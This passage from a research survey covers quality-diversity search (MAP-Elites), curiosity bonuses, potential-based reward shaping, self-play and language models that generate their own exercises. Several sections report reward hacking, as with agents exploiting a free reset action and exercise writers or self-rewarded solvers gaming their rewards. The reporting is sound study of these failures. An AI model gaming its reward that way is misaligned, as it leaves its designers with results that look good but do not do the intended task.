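| None (random start) | A | 4 | Fills the one-guard cell |
| A | A, p | 6 | Fills the two-guard cell |
| A | A, B | 8 | Replaces "A, p" |
| A, B | A, B, C | 12 | Replaces "p, q, r" |

The plan with guards at A and B covers fewer bridges than the plan with guards at p, q and r, but it becomes the parent of the best plan in the three-guard cell. The parent of the A and B plan covered only four bridges.

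A search that keeps only its highest scorers could easily get stuck at guards p, q and r. Moving one guard to the north bank lowers the score from 9 to 8, moving two brings it back to 9, and dismissing one lowers it to 6. Only moving all three at once raises the score. If a plan is a list of seven yes-or-no digits, and each digit flips with a probability of one in seven, about one copy in 137,000 makes this move. MAP-Elites gets from "A, B" to "A, B, C" by flipping one digit. Even if all eight cells are full, so that "A, B" is chosen only one time in eight, this takes about 141 copies on average.

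Mouret and Clune found similar lineages in a harder problem. Neural networks were evolved to detect whether a pattern was present on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. Mouret and Clune sorted the networks into a 512-by-512 grid by total connection cost and by how modular they were. Most elites descended from parents in nearby cells, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites often passed through many different regions of the grid.

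Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found a better single network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimized only for that. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and said they would redo the experiments. They suspect the ordinary algorithm did badly because the problem is deceptive, so the gap may be smaller on other problems.

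A grid can also show a designer something that is hard to write into a reward. In earlier work on soft robots, evolution rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Paying for bone might have produced robots with far too much of it, and nobody knew how much to ask for. If the amount of bone is part of the descriptor, MAP-Elites shows the fastest robot at each level. (AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and revise programs, also keeps a diverse archive.)

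### What the archive provably gains

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) proved that the advantage can be very large. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the (μ+1)-EA, whose population size μ they set to the number of cells in MAP-Elites. Both algorithms started with the same number of random candidates and altered copies in the same way. They differed in that a new candidate competes with the occupant of its cell in MAP-Elites and with the worst member of the whole population in the (μ+1)-EA.

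Their first problem, which generalizes the guard problem, is to choose at most k of n items to maximize a function f of the chosen set. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. It is submodular if an item adds at least as much to a set as to any larger set containing that set. The number of bridges watched has both properties. A guard at p adds three bridges if nobody else is on duty, but only two if A already has a guard.

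Many useful functions are only approximately submodular, and a number γ between 0 and 1 measures how close they come. Take a set L that is already chosen and a group S of further items, and divide the sum of the gains from adding the members of S separately by the gain from adding them together:

γ = the minimum over L and S of [Σ (f(L ∪ {v}) − f(L))] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)], where the sum runs over every v in S.

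For example, if a left shoe and a right shoe are worth 1 each alone but 4 as a pair, the ratio is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A monotone function is submodular exactly when the ratio never falls below 1. In the theorem, L ranges over sets of fewer than k items, and S ranges over sets of up to k items.

MAP-Elites, using the number of chosen items as its descriptor, finds a set whose value is at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best possible. That is about 63 per cent of the best value if γ is 1 and 39 per cent if γ is 0.5. The expected number of evaluations is at most proportional to n²(log n + k), which is polynomial in n. According to Qian and colleagues, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

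The proof follows the route that led to A, B and C. An empty cell accepts any set, so MAP-Elites can fill the cells for smaller and smaller sets, whatever their scores, until it stores the empty set. For any set of fewer than k items, adding some single item closes at least γ/k of the gap to the best value. The enlarged set goes into the next cell unless a set at least as good is already there. After k additions, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − γ/k)^k of the best value, and this fraction is never more than e^(−γ). With three guards and γ = 1, the gap of 12 bridges shrinks to at most 8, then 5.3, then 3.6, so the final plan must watch at least nine bridges.

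Each addition takes at most en(n + 1) copies on average, because the chance of picking the right cell is at least 1/(n + 1) and the chance of changing only the right digit is at least 1/(en).

On a large version of the bridge network, the (μ+1)-EA needs an expected time at least exponential in n to exceed about half the best value. The trap is the same as the one at p, q and r, but escaping it now requires moving a fixed fraction of all the guards in a single step.

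The second problem is set cover, in which each set has a price and the aim is to buy the cheapest collection that covers all m elements. MAP-Elites uses the number of elements covered as its descriptor. In expected polynomial time, it finds a collection that costs at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, or about 5.6 times for 100 elements. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

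In the instance on which the (μ+1)-EA fails, one set covers everything and costs 2ⁿ, while each of the other n − 1 sets covers one element and costs 1. With ten sets, the expensive one costs 1,024 and the nine cheap ones cost 9 together. A population made up of copies of the expensive set can improve only by dropping it and adding all nine others in one step, because any collection that leaves an element uncovered receives a huge penalty. In MAP-Elites, a collection of five cheap sets has its own cell, so it doesn't compete with the expensive set. It can gain cheap sets one at a time until it has all nine, and then it competes with the expensive set and replaces it.

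These bounds on the (μ+1)-EA are averages, and the proofs derive them from extremely unlikely runs. For the set-cover instance with 100 sets, the run used in the proof has a probability of about 1 in 10¹¹³. Such a run would need 10²⁰⁰ attempts on average to escape, so the average over all runs exceeds 10⁸⁶. An average can be that large even if nearly every run is quick, but in this instance ordinary runs would probably get stuck too. About half the random starting collections include the expensive set, and each of these scores higher than any collection that leaves an element uncovered, so they would soon take over the population.

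In the guard problem, some of MAP-Elites' advantage comes from how Qian and colleagues scored plans that exceed the budget. Every such plan scores −1, so the ordinary population gets no guidance back towards the budget. MAP-Elites still finds plans within the budget because its empty cells accept any plan.

### How much depends on the descriptor

The proofs for MAP-Elites work because the descriptor puts the cells in a useful order. When the task is to choose a set of items, adding one item to a solution moves it to the next cell. The greedy algorithm also adds one item at a time, and Qian and colleagues say that their proof follows its behaviour. MAP-Elites therefore matches the guarantee of a simple method made for such problems, once its designer has chosen cells that suit them.

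Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied how the match between descriptor and reward affects MAP-Elites. They used strings of n zeros and ones as candidates and the number of ones as the descriptor. MAP-Elites fills every cell in an expected time of at most order n² log n, whatever the reward. If the reward depends only on the number of ones, filling every cell also finds the best string, however deceptive the reward is. But the proof no longer holds if the meanings of zero and one are swapped at some positions, although the problem is otherwise the same.

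The search can also be hard within a single cell. The cell for strings that are half ones contains on the order of 2ⁿ/√n strings, and if only one of them earns a reward, finding it can take exponential time. The archive also slows the search on easy problems. When the reward is the number of ones, a search that keeps a single candidate needs time of order n log n, about n times less than MAP-Elites.

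Bossek and Sudholt also recount that a simple evolutionary algorithm with a high mutation rate takes exponential time with high probability, not just in rare runs, on some rewards that always rise when a zero becomes a one. The algorithm is slow because it often changes several digits at once and accepts strings with fewer ones. MAP-Elites stores a string whenever it has more ones than any found before, so it still finishes within the n² log n bound.

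Cell size also matters. In Bossek and Sudholt's analysis, wider cells can slow the search badly, because a copy may need several changes at once to cross into the next cell. But in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, Samuelsen and Glette (2018) evolved walking gaits for four simulated robots and found that wider cells did slightly better. With 20,000 evaluations per run, grids of 5 by 5 cells outperformed grids of 7 by 7 or 9 by 9. They judged each grid by the average quality of its elites and the share of its cells that were filled, and a small grid is easier to fill. The size of the random changes had a larger effect than the number of cells.

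*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* presents STAX, an algorithm that uses a learned behaviour descriptor. STAX alternates between searching for novelty, ignoring the reward, and making local improvements to any candidate that has received a reward. In three environments with sparse rewards, it performed about as well as existing methods while needing much less prior information about the task.

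### Bonuses for curiosity

MAP-Elites judges a whole run at once. A reinforcement learner gets feedback during the run, so its designer can also pay for exploration step by step. At step t, the learner receives

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ,

where eₜ is the reward from the task and iₜ is the exploration bonus. The simplest bonus counts visits. If the learner has been in situation s a total of n(s) times, it might receive 1/√n(s), which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

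Counting fails when the agent sees pictures, because it rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar a picture looks, so that a new picture resembling many old ones gets a small bonus. The method was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. After 100 million frames of play, the agent averaged 3,439 points, more than any earlier result.

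Another bonus equals the error a neural network makes when predicting what the learner will see next. This error is small in familiar places and large in unfamiliar ones.

This bonus is also vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. The bonus in the maze's corridors falls towards zero as the network learns them, but a television that shows a random digit at every step keeps giving an average bonus of 8.25, the squared error that remains however long the network trains. If reaching the exit gives a reward of 100 and ends the run, the agent gets more on average from spending thirteen steps in front of the television.

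To test this, researchers put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the picture on the screen. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) recounts that the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal. The paper's method avoids the problem by measuring novelty by the number of actions needed to reach a view from a familiar one. A view one action away does not count as new, however different it looks.

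Rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error would also help, because an agent can't get better at predicting static. This resembles the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues. However, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that measuring improvement takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale. They proposed a simpler bonus, which uses the same arrangement of two networks as the novelty search variant BR-NS. A fixed random target network f turns each picture x into a list of numbers, and a predictor network g learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

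The correct output for the predictor depends only on the current image, not on what comes next, and a network of the same design could produce it exactly. Chance and missing information therefore don't leave a permanent error. Burda and colleagues tested the predictor on handwritten digits, training it on many zeros and a few examples of another digit. Its error on the other digit fell as they added examples of it, as it should if error indicates unfamiliarity. A screen of static could still earn a bonus until the predictor had seen enough static.

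### Montezuma's Revenge, with and without curiosity

Burda and colleagues had the games repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, so that the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the random-network bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 4,753 for humans. Agents given a bonus for errors in predicting the next picture scored only 400. They ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because the random repeats made it impossible to predict when they would cross the boundary, which accidentally recreated the noisy-television problem.

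Curiosity also raised the score when Burda and colleagues removed the game's reward. In the best setting, four of five runs peaked at 6,700 points, and one run visited 21 rooms. The agents collected keys because keys open doors and doors lead to unfamiliar rooms. In this game, finding new places and scoring points require many of the same actions, so the bonus suits the task much as a good descriptor does.

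The bonus helped less in other games. Agents scored about the same with and without it on Solaris, and neither version earned any positive reward on Pitfall. Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge also requires planning that the bonus rarely produced. The level has four single-use keys and six doors, two of which block the last room. The player must therefore save two keys by forgoing the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus helps agents explore the consequences of short-term decisions but not coordinate decisions over a long period.

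Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there, scored far higher on this game. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists average scores of 43,763 and 666,474 for two versions, and a best score of 18,003,200. On Pitfall, the second version averaged 59,494. These scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Go-Explore did part of its training without the random disturbances that many other methods had throughout training.

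*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version also beat the human record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge. This required fixing a fault in the reward, which registered a loss of a million points when the score passed one million and the counter rolled over. No earlier method had scored high enough to trigger the fault. The agents also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, since losing a life didn't reduce the score.

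### Which bonuses leave the best policy alone

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected every reward they could get reliably, the agents began to interact repeatedly with dangerous objects. On Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped in and out of laser gates, because the exploration bonus was now determining what they did as well as how they learned.

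Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. Klassen's lecture slides on their theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example of one that doesn't. A cyclist must ride right along a row of squares to a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for every step. The designer adds a reward of 3 for each step to the right. A step right followed by a step left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a cyclist who keeps repeating these two steps eventually collects more than the goal is worth. Researchers had met the same problem in 1998, when a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

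Taking 3 away for each step to the left fixes the problem, because going back and forth then costs 2, as it did originally. To make this general, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which each later reward counts for less than the one before (it has nothing to do with the γ of submodularity). Over a run through the situations s₀, s₁, … , s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

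[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final situation is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same for a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ approaches zero.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the starting square has a potential of 5. One route passes through a square with potential 8 and ends at potential 0. Its bonuses are 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and 0 − 8 = −8, and the discounted total is 2.2 − 7.2 = −5. Another route passes through a square with potential 2. Its bonuses are −3.2 and −2, and the discounted total is again −5.

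Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true from any later situation. If Q(s, a) is the most the learner can still earn after taking action a in situation s, the bonus changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action is unchanged. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

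Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no other safe choice.

A potential can speed up learning considerably. If Φ(s) equalled the most that the learner could earn from s, the learner could tell immediately whether a move was good. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. The bonus therefore works like a good initial guess and leaves the task unchanged.

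Most curiosity bonuses do not have this form. A bonus based on visit counts depends on the learner's whole history and is always positive, so the bonuses don't cancel out. Designers can multiply the bonus by a small number, but *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that this may weaken the bonus's benefits without guaranteeing that the best policy stays the best.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert such bonuses so that the agent receives them as usual during a run, but the last step subtracts the accumulated total. In two small grid worlds, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the main condition: a bonus must not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. An agent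 that planned perfectly would gain nothing overall from the converted bonus, but it can help a real learner, which improves its estimates before the last step cancels the bonus.

### Searching for the bonus itself

A researcher can search for a bonus that makes learning succeed instead of designing one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) does this in small grid worlds where an agent handles keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate bonus is based on four "needs", each lowered by a different event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing something. Every need starts each run at 0.5, falls when its event occurs, and may grow back over time. The bonus for a step is the fall in V = Σ w h², where h is the size of each need and w is its weight. Twelve numbers describe a candidate, three for each need: its weight, how much its event lowers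 it, and how fast it grows back.

One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns where good candidates tend to be, and the other drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 bonuses on two training tasks. The bonus that CMA-ES selected gave about 0.16 for the first pickup of a run, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first door or box, and nothing for later ones.

Metoyer then tested it on a third task that the search had not used. The score was the agent's success rate averaged over all of training.

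| Bonus | Score on the new task | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| For new views within a run | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with events specific to this task | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched bonus clearly carried over to a new task, but only one was tried, and it resembled the training tasks. The hand-designed bonus did better still, but the comparison cannot show why. On this task, that bonus rewarded only exploration, key pickups and opening the locked door, and its needs kept growing back after being met. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that agents used up the searched bonus for doors on the first door they opened, while the hand-designed bonus kept drawing them towards the locked one. On the training tasks, the tests found no difference between the two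 searched bonuses.

Metoyer's last test gave new agents the CMA-ES bonus and a free action that reset all their needs to zero. This action had not existed during the search. The average score on one training task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved it fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents with no bonus had scored 0.286 on that task.

The algebra of potentials helps explain the collapse. Without discounting, the bonuses in this design also cancel, and their total is V at the start of the run minus V at the end. But the needs can end at different levels, so the total depends on what the agent has done. Its maximum is 0.64. Agents without the reset action collected 0.592 on average, and agents with it collected 0.637, so the shortcut barely increased their total bonus. But it let them get the full 0.64 with a single press in the first step, so they no longer had to touch a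 key or a door.

By the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. Their choices overall stayed close to random, which suggests that they had stopped getting useful guidance towards the task. A search can reject a bonus only for failures that occur in the environments where the bonus is selected, so Metoyer recommends including shortcuts such as resets there, though this protects only against shortcuts somebody has thought of.

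MAP-Elites and potential-based bonuses help a search reach solutions it would otherwise miss, but they do not change which solutions are good. Posting guards at A, B and C was already the best plan before the search, and the archive made it easier to find. Other bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and researchers treat that as a fault to fix. If one of the twelve bridges carried most of the traffic, neither an archive nor a curiosity bonus would lead the town to watch it first, because the reward is the same for every bridge.

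## Self-play and generated tasks: a fixed reward with a changing problem

The bridges never moved, so the best way to guard them was fixed before the search began. In a game, a strategy's score also depends on the opponent. Suppose two copies of a program learn noughts and crosses, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At first, a copy can win by completing a row that its opponent fails to block. Once the opponent learns to block, that strategy earns only draws, even though the reward rule hasn't changed. To win, the copy now has to do something new, such as threatening two rows at once.

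In self-play, a program plays against itself, so its opponent is always evenly matched. The difficulty rises as the program improves, without anyone having to design harder levels, and the reward stays informative. If a player wins with probability p, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for evenly matched players and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99 games in 100. When nearly every game has the same result, the reward gives the learner little information about which moves mattered.

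In noughts and crosses, self-play soon stops driving improvement, because two perfect players draw every game and every reward is then 0. Go and chess have the same limit in principle, but have far too many positions for any program to work through.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

To build AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. It then had the network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and reinforced the winner's moves. DeepMind used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks with a tree search, which tries promising moves, the likely replies to them, and so on.

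In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely have played so early. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues recount in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, not for originality, so self-play reinforced moves that led to wins whether or not a person would have considered them. In Boden's terms, this was exploratory creativity, since the move had always been legal.

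AlphaZero, which also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, dispensed with the human games. It learns as follows:

1. Start with a network whose connections are random. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game as a number v.
2. Play a game against itself. Before each move, run a tree search guided by the network, and count how often the search tries each option.
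3. Choose a move according to these counts.
4. When the game ends, label every position with the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it was.
5. Adjust the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's counts and v moves towards z.
6. Play more games with the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search, which looks further ahead, uses 60 of its 100 trials on that move. Training raises the network's probability towards 60 per cent, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further along good lines of play.

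Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because people who study its games win more often against it, yet further training produces versions that beat them again. The researchers add that people can learn from its play largely because humans invented Go, and that this kind of self-play can't by itself lead to discoveries that combine ideas from several fields.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

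A surprising move may come from an idea that people could learn, or only from more calculation than they could manage. Schut and colleagues looked for learnable ideas in AlphaZero's chess network. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play the search selected with lines it rejected.

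A position produces a long list of numbers z inside the network. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list v, such that the product v · z is higher when the concept is more strongly present. For each concept, they calculated the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

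To find which of the resulting concepts could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could reconstruct them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters took part in the last stage, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each test. Together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

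One concept involved moving a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreating the bishop to the square where most players would have put it in the first place. The pawn advance exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final stage. Answers also counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero. The evidence is better for the neural network students, which improved more when they trained on a concept's examples than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The results suggest that a reward for winning can lead to ideas that are rare in human chess but that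 people can learn.

### Cycling, settling and outrunning

A learner can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest rival switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. AlphaGo's random choice of earlier opponents protects against this cycling. If the pool has equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, the learner gains nothing by switching.

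Two learners can also settle into a way of playing that neither has a reason to improve. If two tennis partners never hit to each other's backhand, neither will discover how weak their own backhand is. Researchers who study coevolution, in which two populations adapt to each other, call this a mediocre stable state. Even a very strong player can have weaknesses that its usual opponent doesn't test. Schut and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to small changes in its input chosen to mislead it.

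A third failure occurs when one side becomes too strong for the other. If a program evolves test cases for another program and the tests become so hard that every candidate fails, all candidates score 0 and their scores give no basis for selection. Self-play between identical copies avoids this because both sides are equally strong, but when one side sets problems and the other solves them, the designer has to add a rule to keep them matched.

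### Obstacle courses and invented games

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, has such a rule. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses and changes the courses as the walkers improve.

1. Begin with a flat course and an untrained walker.
2. Train each walker on its own course, with a reward for moving forward without falling.
3. From time to time, make altered copies of the courses that the walkers handle well. A copy might have a wider gap or a taller stump.
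4. Try the parent course's walker on each copy. Discard the copy if the score is very low, because the course is too hard, or very high, because it is too easy.
5. Add the remaining copies that differ most from earlier courses, each with the best available walker. If there are too many active courses, retire the oldest.
6. Regularly test walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor outperforms the resident walker, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.

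The last step matters because a walker can get stuck on its own course. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee, which worked well enough there. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, it beat the kneeling one. The stumps had served as an unplanned stepping stone to better walking on flat ground. Hughes and colleagues report that transfers eventually let POET's walkers master courses that walkers trained directly on them could not solve.

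DeepMind's XLand varies the game as well as the terrain. In its second version, an agent called AdA moves through a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects, with a goal such as holding a black pyramid. To get one, it may have to discover by experiment that a pyramid appears when a yellow ball touches a purple cube. Combining layouts, rules and goals gives 25 billion possible tasks. Training favours the tasks from which AdA seems likely to learn most, so the selection changes as AdA improves. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA gradually became able to handle more kinds of tasks it had never seen in training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

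### Language models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write programming exercises and to solve them. Each exercise is built from a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. For example, given the input 1, 2, 3 and a program that reverses a list, it must predict 3, 2, 1. In another type of exercise, it must write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The system runs each proposed program twice in a Python interpreter, which supplies the correct answers, and rejects the program if it fails or gives two different outputs.

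The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's reward for writing an exercise is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. This formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues intended it to favour moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for an exercise solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

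The average score of a code-trained model with 7 billion parameters rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding benchmarks. On mathematics, which the exercises did not cover, it rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent. The combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of this size trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems. The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and it's unclear from these averages whether it gained new abilities or used existing ones more reliably.

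Difficulty turned out to be a poor measure of an exercise's usefulness. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unproved theorem, a second copy of the model wrote an easier related one for practice, with a reward much like the one in Absolute Zero. Over a long run, the second copy increasingly wrote long statements with parts joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems had this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the originals. The first copy could prove more and more of them, but they helped it little with the original theorems.

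To prevent this drift, Bailey and colleagues had a third copy, the Guide, score how clear and relevant each practice theorem was. According to curves fitted to the results, the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the originals with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The difference is small, since the fitted values can vary by about 1.1 per cent. Showing the writer the unproved theorems mattered more. A writer with neither these theorems nor the Guide gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

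*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards an exercise more the closer it would come to shifting the solver's parameters in the same direction as a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts, which is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The reference set consisted of 32 mathematics problems with solutions. Replacing Absolute Zero's difficulty reward with this one, and changing nothing else, raised scores by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. In a single run that did not train the exercise writer, the mathematics score was 48.0 per cent, compared with 47.7 for Absolute Zero's reward.

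In a Lean version of the method, the reference was the proof of a theorem shown to the writer. By iteration 75, near copies of that theorem made up 96 per cent of the eligible proposals, many with only the names changed. Adding a factor that lowered the reward for similar wording suppressed the copying.

R-Zero, a 2025 system that writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, cannot check answers with Python or Lean, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*. The average score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 per cent by the third round, then fell to 34.6 per cent by the tenth. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5 per cent of the questions valid in the first round but 39.5 per cent in the fifth.

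R-Zero's filter made this worse. It kept questions that drew conflicting answers from the solver, because conflict was taken as a sign of suitable difficulty, but answers also conflict when a question contradicts itself or lacks a condition. In the fifth round, only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed the filter were valid. Li and colleagues tested the effect of faulty questions by repairing 507 of them in a training set of 1,273. Solvers trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 per cent, and those trained on the original set scored 46.5 per cent, so faulty questions caused at least part of the decline.

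The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17 per cent of the training questions in the first round and 69 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares the wording, so the same problem in different words counts as new. Novelty search has the same weakness when a descriptor separates behaviours that do not differ usefully.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied both the reward and the filter in a loop like Absolute Zero's. With the Python check on new exercises in place, accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried. Solvers rewarded for agreement ended up giving nearly unanimous wrong answers, and because these earned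 full reward, training gave no signal to change them. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed too, because the writer produced programs whose output changed from run to run.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to POET, with a population of language models and a growing archive of tasks. A large model writes harder, easier or different versions of existing tasks, depending on how many models in the population solve them. A judge model rejects near repeats, and the system discards tasks that no model can solve. The system creates new models by merging the parameters of two existing ones and adding random changes. It keeps models that do well on different tasks.

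Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Averaged over four model families, groups of eight evolved models had 2.0 per cent more coverage than eight attempts by a standard model. They also beat a single, much larger model by 10.2 per cent, but that model had only one attempt at each question. When each group had to give one answer, it did slightly worse than the larger model. Changing the tasks during the run gave 3.6 per cent more coverage than evolving models on a fixed set of generated tasks.

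### What stays fixed and where the gains stop

All these systems change the problem, but only within limits set by their designers.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The opponent | Rules of the game, reward for the result |
| POET | Courses and walkers | Features a course can have, the walker's body |
| AdA | Choice of task, the agent's skills | Objects, rules and goals available, size of the network |
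| Absolute Zero | Exercises and the model | Types of exercise, Python, both reward formulas |
| Bailey and colleagues' prover | Practice theorems, their writer and the solver | Original theorems, Lean, the Guide |
| Dai and colleagues' population | Tasks and models | Task-writing model, initial models |

If these limits explain where novelty runs out, relaxing them should help. It did for AdA, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues report that either more tasks or a larger network enabled the agent to handle a wider range of environments, so the fixed set of tasks explains only part of the plateau. They also claim that POET will stop making progress once its walkers can handle every possible terrain, which is a prediction from its design.

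When Bailey and colleagues froze the task writer, the supply of useful practice theorems shrank as the solver mastered the kinds that the writer tended to produce. Lean can express infinitely many theorems, so the shortage came from the frozen writer rather than the language. Training the writer led to more proofs of the original theorems, with or without the Guide, as long as the writer was shown the unproved ones.

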